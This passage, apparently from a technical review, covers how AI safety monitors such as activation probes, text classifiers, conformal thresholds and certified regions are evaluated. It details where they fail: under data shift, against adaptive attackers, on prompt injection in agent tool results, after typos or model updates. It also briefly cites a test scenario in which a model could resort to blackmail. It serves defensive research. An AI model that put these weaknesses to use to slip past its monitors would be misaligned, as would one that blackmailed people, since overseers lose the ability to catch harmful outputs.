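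*Activation Monitoring* reports that simple probes were more robust to adversarial pressure than much larger text classifiers, whatever level of access the attacker had. The two types of monitor also made uncorrelated errors. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. However, an attacker who knows about both can look for inputs that fool them together.

Anthropic's final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines the two types. A linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which uses both a probe and a text classifier. In over 1,700 hours of red teaming, the full system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of the systems Cunningham and colleagues tested.

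## What guarantees can a monitor have besides expressivity?

An expressivity proof describes the monitors an architecture could produce, while other guarantees apply to a trained monitor. A developer can show that a trained monitor does about as well as a heuristic, that one of its error rates stays below a limit, or that it flags everything in some region of its input space. None of these requires one monitor to contain another.

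### Doing no worse than the heuristic

The simplest way to avoid doing worse than a heuristic is to keep the heuristic as a candidate. The developer trains the new monitor, fixes one threshold for it and another for the heuristic, tests both on labelled cases not used in training or tuning, and deploys the one that makes fewer errors.

A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how reliable this choice is. For a fixed monitor with true error rate $R$ and measured error rate $\hat R$ on $n$ independent cases,

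$$\Pr\left(|\hat R-R|\ge t\right)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the usual bound for held-out data in this way. With two monitors, the probability that at least one estimate is off by $t$ or more is at most the sum of the two probabilities, $4e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2n}}.$$

With 2,000 cases, $t$ is about 0.033, so with 95% confidence both estimates are within 3.3 percentage points of the truth. Let $C$ be the chosen monitor and $B$ the better one. Then

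$$R(C)\ \le\ \hat R(C)+t\ \le\ \hat R(B)+t\ \le\ R(B)+2t.$$

The middle step holds because the developer chose the monitor with fewer measured errors. The chosen monitor is therefore at most about 6.6 points worse than the better one. With 20,000 cases, the two figures fall to about 1.0 and 2.1 points.

These figures are pessimistic. Comparing two rules requires only an upper bound for one and a lower bound for the other (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025). This replaces $\ln 80$ with $\ln 40$ and cuts the possible loss from 6.6 points to 6.1. The possible loss is much smaller if the two monitors usually agree, because only the cases where they disagree affect the choice. If they disagree on 4% of 2,000 cases, it is about 0.7 points by a normal approximation.

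The bound weakens slowly as the number of candidates grows. If a developer used the same 2,000 cases to choose among all 576 settings in CHARM's search grid plus one heuristic, the possible loss would rise from 6.6 to about 10 points. Having too few harmful cases is a bigger problem. If only 100 of the 2,000 cases are harmful, each monitor's estimated miss rate can be off by about 15 points.

The bound also no longer holds when the data change. A developer using NQ results would have chosen CHARM over Lookback Lens, but the CHARM trained on NQ did worse than Lookback Lens on CNN's news summaries.

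If we run both monitors and raise an alarm when either does, the pair catches every harmful text that the heuristic alone would catch. Adding a monitor never removes an alarm, so this guarantee holds whatever the data, even after such changes. However, the false alarm rate can rise to as much as the sum of the two monitors' rates. For example, two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless texts flag at most 2% together.

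### Building the heuristic into training

A developer might instead start training from parameters that reproduce the heuristic. For CHARM, the containment proof supplies most of these parameters. But training changes them to reduce the training loss, and a lower training loss can come with more errors on new data. Gradient descent on small random batches doesn't guarantee a lower training loss at every step either. The starting point is a safeguard only if the developer saves it and includes it in the held-out comparison.

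Adding the heuristic's score as an input makes exact containment easy. A monitor that ends in a weighted sum can reproduce the heuristic by giving that score a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero, but training may still produce other weights.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, built monitors of this kind by combining the scores of two others. One used a language model's activations, and the other used only the visible text and related information. On a benchmark of high-stakes inputs, the combination reached an AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 94.5% and 94.0% for the two monitors separately.

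The result was different on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads tool results containing planted malicious instructions. The monitors had to predict whether the agent would follow those instructions. In cross-validation on the training data, the combination scored 88.8% and the text-based monitor alone scored 90.2%. The difference is within sampling error, but it shows that adding an input does not guarantee improvement.

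### Bounded error rates

Conformal risk control turns any monitor's score into an alarm rule with a limit on one type of error. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models as they generate text.

In their setup, a separate model called a verifier scores the output after each step, such as a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. Low scores suggest trouble, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first score below a threshold $\lambda$. To choose $\lambda$, the developer collects $n$ safe outputs that the verifier has not been trained on. Let $k(\lambda)$ be the number of them that would set off an alarm. For a false-alarm limit $\varepsilon$, the developer takes the largest $\lambda$ that satisfies

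$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon .$$

The added 1 counts the next output as if it were also a false alarm. With 100 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, the rule permits four false alarms among them, one fewer than it would without the added 1.

A safe output causes a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below $\lambda$. In the example, $\lambda$ is the fifth-lowest of the 100 minimum scores, so a new safe output's minimum score falls below $\lambda$ only if it is among the five lowest of all 101. If every rank is equally likely, the probability of a false alarm is 5/101, or just under 5%.

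Every rank is equally likely if the outputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) stresses that exchangeability applies to whole conversations, so turns within a conversation may depend on each other, as they do when an attacker adapts.

The 5% limit is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 100 independent outputs, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 44% of such sets. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the rate below the limit for all but a small share of calibration sets. At 95% confidence, an exact calculation permits only one false alarm among the 100 outputs instead of four. It also requires at least 59 safe outputs, because no useful threshold qualifies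 with fewer. Gao had only 23 independent safe cases on a benchmark of web tasks, so the monitor there could not raise any alarms.

#### Which error, and against whom

The same method can limit missed detections if the developer calibrates on harmful outputs and chooses the smallest threshold that keeps misses within the limit. Neither limit is enough alone, because a useless monitor can meet the false-alarm limit by never raising an alarm or the miss limit by always raising one. The number of harmful outputs a monitor catches at a given false-alarm limit depends on its score.

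Whether an attacker can break the guarantee also depends on which error it limits. A limit on false alarms requires only that the safe outputs be exchangeable, so an attacker who invents a new jailbreak can evade the monitor but can't raise its false-alarm rate on ordinary users. A limit on misses requires the attacks to be exchangeable, and attackers have a strong incentive to change theirs. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guarantee on the share of attacks blocked held in most cases but not all.

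Ordinary data can shift too. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that was calibrated to flag 1% of legitimate emails from one collection but flagged 2.1% of those from another. On AgentDojo, thresholds that Gao calibrated for at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time.

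If new outputs are independent of the calibration set, a shift in their distribution raises the expected false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A distance of 0.1 raises a 5% limit to 15%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a looser bound that also covers dependent data, and they show how to restore the original limit if the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become. An operator rarely knows these changes in frequency or the total variation distance.

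#### A simple threshold against sequential tests

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the history of scores, unlike a single threshold. It applies a sequential test, which stays statistically valid as data arrive. For each step, it trains a classifier to estimate how many times more likely the scores so far would be for a failing output than for a successful one. The monitor raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough.

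Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematical reasoning and on harmful conversations. Every method kept to its false-alarm limits except a version of E-valuator with a theoretical cut-off instead of a calibrated one, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on one model's solutions. The news summary *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives approximate results at a false-alarm limit of 20%. "Delay" is the average share of the output that had appeared before a correct alarm.

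| Data | Caught by threshold (%) | Caught by E-valuator (%) | Delay, threshold (%) | Delay, E-valuator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80 | 80 | 35 | 40 |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75 | 76 | 40 | 49 |
| FineHarm | 99.5 | 99.5 | 14 | 14 |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32 | 54 | 26 | 55 |

The threshold did as well as the sequential test on three of the four datasets. On Anthropic Red Teaming, where people tried over several turns to draw harmful replies from a model, the threshold caught far fewer cases. Its average delay there was shorter, but this is hard to interpret because each method's average covers only the cases it caught, so a monitor that misses slow, subtle attacks will look fast.

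Sadhuka and colleagues had judged simple thresholds less favourably. On HotpotQA, with false alarms limited to 40%, a calibrated threshold caught 36% of failures and E-valuator caught 78%. But the threshold's actual false-alarm rate was only 12%, far below the limit, while E-valuator's was 31%. The verifier was a language model that wrote its probabilities as text. If it mostly wrote a few round numbers, many outputs would have had the same score, and no threshold could have come close to the limit without exceeding it.

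The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between these methods. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with the lowest token log probability in each step, a per-step version of one of the heuristics in LOS-Net's theorem that requires no extra computation. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%, though the limit was equally valid for both scores. A more expressive monitor can therefore be useful under a conformal guarantee if training gives it a better score, but the guarantee itself does not depend on expressivity.

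The guarantee also extends to pairs of monitors. Zhang and colleagues prove that if two monitors each block at least 95% of attacks, halting a conversation when either would halt it also blocks at least 95%. If both must agree, each monitor needs to be calibrated to 97.5% to keep the 95% guarantee, because their misses can add up to 5%.

### Certified regions

Formal verification aims to prove that a classifier makes no errors within a specified region of inputs, whereas statistical guarantees allow some. This is hard for text because there is no obvious set of "all texts close to this one" to check. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines regions in a classifier's representation space.

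Their subject is guardrail classifiers, which filter a language model's inputs and outputs. In the ones they study, a transformer turns the text into a list of numbers $x$, and a final layer computes the score $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and always rises with its input. Kezins and colleagues run known harmful prompts through the transformer and draw a box around the resulting points, so that each coordinate $x_i$ lies between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. The lowest value of $w\cdot x+b$ anywhere in the box is

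$$z_{\min}=b+\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i).$$

A linear classifier's lowest score over a box is at the corner that takes each feature's lower limit where its weight is positive and its upper limit where its weight is negative. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

For example, let $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$, with the first coordinate between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1.5. The worst corner is (1, 1.5), where $z=0.5$ and the score is 0.62. At a threshold of 0.5, this certifies the whole box. If a single harmful prompt stretches the second coordinate's range to 3, the worst corner becomes (1, 3), with a score of 0.27, and certification fails even if no text has a representation near that corner.

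#### What the three classifiers showed

Kezins and colleagues trained classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and built the regions from 10,000 toxic prompts. They tried a single box around all the prompts and separate boxes around clusters of them, with the axes rotated for a tighter fit. They also tried two thresholds, one low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts in a test set, but certification failed in every configuration.

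The failures for the single box are real, but ordinary testing was enough to find them. When the classifier was run on the 10,000 prompts, some already scored far below the thresholds, with minimum scores of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. A box that encloses a prompt the classifier misses can never pass. The paper nevertheless presents this result as proof of safety holes that ordinary testing can't rule out.

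A second method replaces the boxes with a Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell-shaped clouds fitted to the harmful points. The final layer turns each cloud into a bell curve of scores, and the method uses these curves to calculate the share of the modelled harmful points that score above the threshold.

| Classifier | Harmful test prompts caught (%) | Modelled share caught (%) | Modelled share, lower threshold (%) |
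|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86 | 55 | 100 |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 90 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Llama's two thresholds are identical. These percentages describe the fitted clouds, which may fit poorly. BERT's share at the lower threshold of 0.13 is 100%, but at least one prompt used to fit its cloud scored 0.070, below that threshold. At the usual threshold, BERT's modelled share is 31 points lower than the share of test prompts it caught. A direct count over the 10,000 prompts would require no assumption about the cloud's shape.

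#### From a region to a set of texts

Even a successful certificate would cover points in representation space, which don't correspond exactly to harmful texts for several reasons. One is that the box may leave out many harmful texts. A single box contained 83% of the harmful prompts not used to build it for GPT-2, but only 23% for Llama. Llama was the most accurate of the three classifiers, so high accuracy doesn't make the harmful region easy to enclose.

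The box may also contain points that no text can produce. Kezins and colleagues could not convert their counterexamples back into prompts, so a failed certificate does not give a developer a new attack to defend against.

Finally, the proof covers only the last layer, so it doesn't establish where the transformer will place a reworded prompt. A disguised request for harmful content could land outside every certified box, and the certificate would still be correct.

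The corner calculation also works unchanged for a linear probe on averaged activations, because the probe has the same form as the final layer. It can fail for more expressive probes. For example, the score $z^2$ is 1 at both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 but 0 in the middle, so checking only the ends would miss the lowest value. The polynomial classifier includes terms of this kind, and CHARM's score is not a simple function of its inputs either. Certifying either one would take slower or less exact methods.

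### How these guarantees compare with an expressivity proof

| Guarantee | What it promises | What it assumes | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Some parameters reproduce the heuristic | The architecture and input limits in the proof | The developer changes the architecture, for example by adding an attention threshold |
| Held-out selection | The chosen monitor is nearly as good as the better candidate | Independent labelled cases that neither monitor was fitted to | The data shift, or the developer reuses the cases for tuning |
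| Alarm if either monitor alarms | Every harmful text the heuristic catches stays caught | Both monitors run on every text | The developer changes the heuristic or its threshold |
| Conformal risk control | A limit on false alarms or on misses | Exchangeable cases of the relevant kind | Ordinary traffic shifts, or attackers change methods |
| Certified region | The classifier flags every point in the region | A fixed final layer with a known form | A harmful text falls outside the region |

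A developer can establish two of the guarantees in the table before training the new monitor, and both survive retraining. Containment survives because it depends on the architecture, not the parameter values. Raising an alarm whenever either monitor does still catches everything the heuristic catches, however the other monitor behaves. Retraining invalidates the guarantees from a held-out comparison, a conformal threshold or a certified region until the developer repeats the work. This matters for monitors that developers update often to keep up with attackers or changes in the monitored model.

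A monitor can meet some guarantees and fail others. For example, a monitor that flags every text meets any limit on misses and passes every region certificate. CHARM can represent this monitor by ignoring its inputs and always returning a high score, and the proof that CHARM contains Lookback Lens does not rule out that training will produce it. A limit on false alarms would rule it out, as would a held-out comparison with any heuristic that makes clearly fewer errors.

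## What evidence should practitioners ask for?

Most guarantees a monitor can have depend on labelled test cases, and a careless test can make a weak monitor look strong. Several recent studies show how this happens, and each suggests evidence to ask for before relying on a monitor.

### Fair baselines

If a new monitor includes an older one as a special case, the developer should tune both with equal care before comparing them. CHARM's lead over Lookback Lens shrank when Frasca and colleagues tuned just one of the older method's settings.

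The comparison should also include a plain linear probe, which needs tuning too. Frasca and colleagues trained linear probes on three layers of Llama-2-7B. On NQ, the layer 24 probe reached 73.0% and the layer 32 probe 67.4%. CHARM reached 74.8%, so it leads by 1.8 or 7.4 points, depending on which of these two layers the baseline uses.

Linear probes can be hard to beat. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) introduced a hallucination probe called DRIFT, which uses 49,164 features from four layers of Llama-3.3-70B. They compared it with SAPLMA, a 2023 method that they ran as a logistic regression on the last token's activations at one layer. Across 12 language models, both averaged 87.9% on the question-answering benchmark HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, SAPLMA averaged 70.6% and DRIFT 66.9%.

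Nearly all of DRIFT's features are differences between the activations of two layers. A weighted sum of such differences is also a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear probe on DRIFT's four layers can compute it. A linear probe on three of those layers averaged 88.3% on HaluBench and 71.8% on TruthfulQA.

### Clean test data

Test scores are misleading if the test set contains near-copies of the training data. The original split of the Lookback Lens data allowed this because it assigned individual passages, rather than whole responses, to the training and test sets. If each response yields five passages and a random 80% of all passages go into the training set, a test passage has a 99.8% chance of coming from the same response as at least one training passage. Frasca and colleagues therefore re-split the data by whole response.

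Overlap doesn't always change the result much. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in a published test set for predicting refusals also appeared in its training set. A monitor that combined activations and text had an AUROC of 93.5% on the full test set and 94.3% on the 762 requests that were not in the training set. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, it caught 71.9% of refusals in the full set and 70.6% in the smaller one. Only a separate test on those 762 requests could show that the overlap had little effect.

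A second problem is that the wording of the test cases can give away the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu studied this by running 22 hallucination detectors on six datasets, using all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on 11 other models. In four datasets, the prompt already contains the answer text, both correct and hallucinated. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model writes its answer freely and the label is added afterwards.

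A control method scored the word overlap between hallucinated and reference answers, without using the language model. The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for this control, the two supervised probes and five other published methods.

| Method | HaluEval (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | RAGTruth (%) | HaluBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 98 | 69 | – | 77 |
| DRIFT | 96 | 73 | 47 | 91 |
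| SAPLMA | 54 | 75 | 46 | 91 |
| MIND | 48 | 53 | 51 | 67 |
| HaloScope | 50 | 51 | 51 | 67 |
| SEPs | 56 | 52 | 49 | 67 |
| ACT | 48 | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| HalluShift | 45 | 43 | 52 | 31 |

On HaluEval, the control did better than DRIFT. The control uses the reference answer, which an operator wouldn't have, so its high score shows only that wording could explain DRIFT's result. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When the language model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 96% to 62%.

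Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that MIND, HaloScope, SEPs, ACT and HalluShift perform near chance, which is true in the first three columns of the results table. On HaluBench, four of the five scored between 62% and 67%, above chance but below the text-only control. Leaked answers cannot explain why the five methods failed, because they did no better on HaluEval, where the answers leak most.

According to the paper's text, every method scores between 43% and 57% on RAGTruth, but the reported results include 78% for a probe on how activations vary across ten sampled answers and 39% for a method called PRISM.

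*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, reports different results for some of these methods. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA scored between 70% and 78%, and MIND between 63% and 84%. Li, Fang and colleagues used smaller models than Hussain and Kantarcioglu did, had each model write its own responses, and labelled those responses with GPT-4o-mini. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used RAGTruth's human labels for responses written by older models, so Llama-3.3-70B was probably reading another model's text. They also wrote their own version of MIND. A near-chance score in one study is therefore weak evidence that a method fails everywhere.

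If one program wrote all the harmful conversations in a safety dataset and real users wrote the harmless ones, a probe could learn to recognise the program's style rather than harm. A simple classifier trained on word counts would reveal this with little effort.

### The right target

A monitor can also score well by detecting something other than the behaviour it is meant to predict. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026 workshop paper) tested whether three kinds of internal signal can warn of harmful text or actions before a model produces them, and all three failed in some way.

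The first was a direction in activation space that perfectly separates a fine-tuned version of a Qwen coding model from the original, with an AUROC of 100%. But its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts taken from just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the researchers supplied an unsafe beginning and the model continued it. If those 342 cases are independent, the true detection rate for such cases is below 0.9% with 95% confidence.

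The second was a set of probes on Llama-3.1-8B, reading the last token of an unsafe beginning. The probes identified the prompt's topic with 99.9% accuracy. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 80.1%, only 5.1 points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one topic and tested on another showed no gain in five of six pairings. A probe that has mostly learned which topics tend to go wrong would produce this pattern.

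The third study used directions for emotion concepts in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The directions had sensible meanings, but two versions of the scenario with the same opening had indistinguishable activations until the first word that differed. Activations depend only on the text so far, so no probe could tell such cases apart before that word. Adding the emotion directions to the activations changed the model's behaviour, but tests with directions for cats, weather, sports and geography weakened the case that the effect was specific to emotion.

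These results concern three signals, and a probe trained on more varied examples of the behaviour might do better. Still, they suggest it is useful to test a probe on examples that share a topic and differ only in what the model does.

Finer labels also help. Alfano and colleagues point out that one label for a whole conversation cannot show whether a probe distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless refusal. They had a language model divide each conversation into chunks and label each one separately, keeping a label only if every line of questioning about the cyber policy led to the same verdict. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves the most ambiguous chunks out of the test, so the 93.1% detection rate applies to the clearer cases.

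### The operating point

An operator chooses one threshold and has to deal with the alarms it produces. How many of those alarms are real depends on how common harm is. If a fraction $\pi$ of cases is harmful, the monitor catches a fraction $d$ of them, and its false-positive rate is $f$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose one case in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful cases with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million cases, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags 9,999 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real.

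That may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a second automatic check, but it would be unacceptable if each alarm blocked a user or went to a human reviewer. A second monitor with the same error rates, and errors independent of the first monitor's, would leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones.

Verifying a low false-positive rate also requires many harmless test cases. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent harmless cases is $(1-f)^n$. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 cases, that chance is just under 5%, so a test with no false alarms in 3,000 harmless cases shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.1%. The table applies the same calculation to three rates, again with one harmful case in 10,000 and 90% detection.

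| False-positive rate | False alarms per million cases | Share of alarms that are real | Harmless test cases needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 29,956 |

Even the monitor with a perfect record on 3,000 cases could therefore have about 11 false alarms for every real one. A single false alarm among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The cases must also be independent, so 3,000 turns from 100 conversations are not enough.

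### From scores to alarms for agents

A monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm when an agent works through many steps. If each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, over ten steps and 64% over 20. Keeping the chance at 5% for a ten-step task would require a rate of about 0.5% per step. Real steps resemble each other, so with a 5% rate per step, the true chance over ten steps may be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms per task.

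Gao examined how much of a high AUROC remains after this kind of accounting. Gao set thresholds on separate calibration data so that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate would stay within 5% or 10%. The monitors combined activations with information from the visible text.

| Task | AUROC (%) | Caught at 5% limit (%) | Caught at 10% limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 95.7 | 64.2 | 74.2 |
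| Predicting refusals | 93.5 | 71.9 | 78.2 |

The results were much worse on AgentDojo, the benchmark that plants malicious instructions in tool results. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case. A probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 92% across individual runs. But with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once. With the threshold set for 10%, it caught four.

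A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch no harmful cases at a low false-positive rate. If 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92% score below every harmful case, the AUROC is 92%. But any threshold that flags fewer than 8% of harmless cases catches no harmful ones.

The results also depended on how a case was defined. When Gao counted only the first run of each case, a monitor that used only the visible text caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting. When a case consisted of all ten runs, it caught 2 of 38. A case with ten harmless runs has ten chances to trigger a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher. An overall false alarm rate can also hide higher rates for some kinds of cases. The text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14% of those that involved the messaging service Slack.

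Choosing between monitors by AUROC can select the worse one. Gao retrained a refusal monitor to focus on the highest-scoring cases. AUROC fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, but at the 10% setting the monitor caught 81.1% of refusals, up from 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. The experiment shows that AUROC and the detection rate at a given setting can rank monitors differently, but it doesn't establish that the new training method is better, because Gao had seen the test results before running it.

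None of the monitors met Gao's standard for a valid alarm policy, which included catching 80% of positive cases at both limits. Gao chose the 80% figure. The AgentDojo results come from one 7-billion-parameter agent and one type of attack, with only 38 positive cases, below Gao's minimum of 40. Few deployed agents make ten attempts at each task, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

### What the activations add

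A probe should also improve on what an operator could learn from the text alone. In principle, some text monitor can match any given probe if it sees everything the model saw. This is because the model computes its activations from that text, so any function of the activations is also a function of the text. But that monitor may be impossible to find or too expensive to use, so whether activations help in practice depends on how the probe compares with available text monitors on accuracy, cost and the amount of training data needed.

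Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared the two kinds of monitor on the same responses from Qwen2.5-32B. One text monitor was a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned for the task. The other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier with 4 billion parameters. They set every threshold to flag 5% of harmless calibration responses.

| Monitor | AUROC (%) | Harmful responses caught (%) | Harmless responses flagged (%) |
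|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 98.2 | 98.6 | 19.0 |
| Last-token probe | 97.2 | 95.4 | 10.4 |
| Rolling probe | 97.1 | 96.2 | 12.2 |
| Attention probe | 96.5 | 96.8 | 14.5 |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 99.5 | 98.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99.6 | 96.8 | 5.6 |

The mean probe's AUROC is only 1.4 points below Qwen3Guard's, but at the chosen threshold it flagged more than three times as many harmless responses as Qwen3Guard, and nearly four times as many as intended. The attention probe had the lowest AUROC, although its function class contains the mean probe.

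The probes did better when they had to raise an alarm while the model was still generating its response. The rolling probe caught 91.3% of harmful responses and flagged 1.7% of harmless ones. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and flagged 5.8%. Its median first alarm came 3.4% of the way through the response, compared with 14.3% for the rolling probe.

The clearest advantage of probes was how little computation they added. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the rolling probe. An operator who has to run the text through a second model to get activations loses this advantage.

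Alfano and colleagues found the opposite ranking on accuracy. Their cyber-misuse probe caught many more harmful passages than a text monitor built on Kimi K3. They trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks. If the text monitor had no comparable training, part of the probe's lead came from the labels rather than the activations. Comparing the probe with a text monitor fine-tuned on the same chunks would be a fairer test of what the activations add.

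In Gao's results as well, activations added less when the text baseline was stronger. On high-stakes inputs, adding activations to a simple word-based monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 37.8% to 64.2%. For refusals, where the text baseline also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, activations raised detection from 61.3% to 71.9%. On AgentDojo at the 10% setting, where the baseline used similar forecasts, activations added nothing: with or without them, the monitor caught 22 of 38 harmful cases and flagged 15 of 75 harmless ones. The tasks differ, so the stronger baselines may not be why the gain shrank.

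#### Rankings across tasks

The monitor that performs best on one task may not perform best on another. Li and colleagues compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets and four main language models. Some detectors used only generated text, some also used token probabilities, and others used internal states. The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.2-3B for four detectors, each the best of all the detectors on one of the four tasks.

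| Detector | Main input | Summaries (%) | Code (%) | Tool use (%) | Multilingual questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction test) | Repeated answers | 70.0 | 56.2 | 68.3 | 74.9 |
| Self-evaluation | Model's probability that its answer is false | 59.3 | 77.4 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| SAR | Probabilities of repeated answers | 53.9 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 80.3 |
| MIND | Activations | 59.4 | 65.5 | 88.0 | 75.1 |

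Access to internal states raised the best scores but not the average. On this model, detectors that use internal states averaged 65.9%, and those that use only probabilities averaged 66.5%. Within the first group, overall scores ranged from 56.7% for CCS to 75.5% for MIND.

Li and colleagues report more than 500 scores by task, and none is below 50%, although detectors with no real signal should score below 50% about half the time. This may be because the evaluation reversed a detector's score whenever that helped. An operator without labels for a new task would not know when to do this, so the weakest detectors may be less useful than they look.

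These results are for hallucination, and nobody has run an equally broad comparison of deception probes in this benchmark. But there is no clear reason to expect probe rankings to be more stable for deception, so a safety team should test candidate probes on its own tasks and model.

### Shifts, updates and cost

Earlier experiments on new topics, longer prompts and disguised attacks showed that scores on familiar data poorly predict performance elsewhere. David, Fomin and LeVi found in *Latent Undertow* that small changes can matter too. Ordinary typing errors rotated the direction that a probe reads by 43 to 56 degrees at the altered token, even though the message's meaning and the model's reply stayed essentially the same. The effect fell below 15% within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads a single position is more exposed than one that combines many. A developer can add typos to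 existing test prompts with almost no effort.

Safety tests should include attackers who can adapt to the monitor. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had developed against Beam, the model their probe monitors. They estimate that the probe would cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, assuming that every attack flagged by the end of the response is blocked. But replayed attacks cannot adapt to the probe. Guan and colleagues also tested only attacks that did not adapt to the safeguard.

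A monitor's test results may also no longer hold after the monitored model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested fixed probes on updated models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, left most probes largely intact, but fine-tuning a small set of parameters often made probes unreliable. The relevant information usually remained in the activations, but the probe's weights no longer lined up with it. Realigning the activations sometimes repaired the probe without new labels. The probe's output doesn't reveal the problem, so the paper recommends retesting after any change to the model's weights.

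An update can also increase the need for a monitor. After Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained 14-billion-parameter model on harmless data, the average success rate of two jailbreaks rose from 5.8% to 50.0%. Using a probe to flag replies and replacing the flagged ones with refusals cut that rate to 4.2%, and the share of harmless requests refused rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe read the replies through a separate, unmodified model, so this result doesn't show that a probe on the fine-tuned model would have kept working.

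Finally, estimates of a probe's speed and hardware needs should reflect the system as the operator will run it. With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues' probe slowed Beam's text generation by only 0.6%, but it required an extra GPU. Detectors that need several answers from the model take much longer. On a set of questions about films, Frasca and colleagues measured 5.9 seconds per response for semantic entropy, which generates ten more answers and compares their meanings. CHARM took around a ten-thousandth of a second and was more accurate (80.3% against 70.1%).

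### A checklist

- Compare the monitor with the heuristic it contains, a linear probe on the best layer and a text monitor, and tune all of them on the same validation data.
- If the developer cites a containment proof, check that the deployed configuration meets its conditions.
- Keep whole conversations, documents and sources on one side of the split between training and test data.
- Run a simple word-based classifier on the test set to find out whether the wording gives away the labels.
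- State what the monitor should predict and when, and include test cases with the same topic but different behaviour.
- Fix the threshold on separate data, then report detection and false alarms per conversation or task, including the number of cases behind each figure.
- Use at least 3,000 independent harmless cases to support a false-positive rate of 0.1%.
- Estimate how many alarms a day the monitor will raise on real traffic, and how many of them will be real.
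- Without changing the threshold, test new topics, long inputs, typing errors and attackers who can see the monitor's decisions.
- Repeat the tests after every change to the monitored model's weights.
- Measure computation, delay and reviewers' time in the system that will run the monitor.
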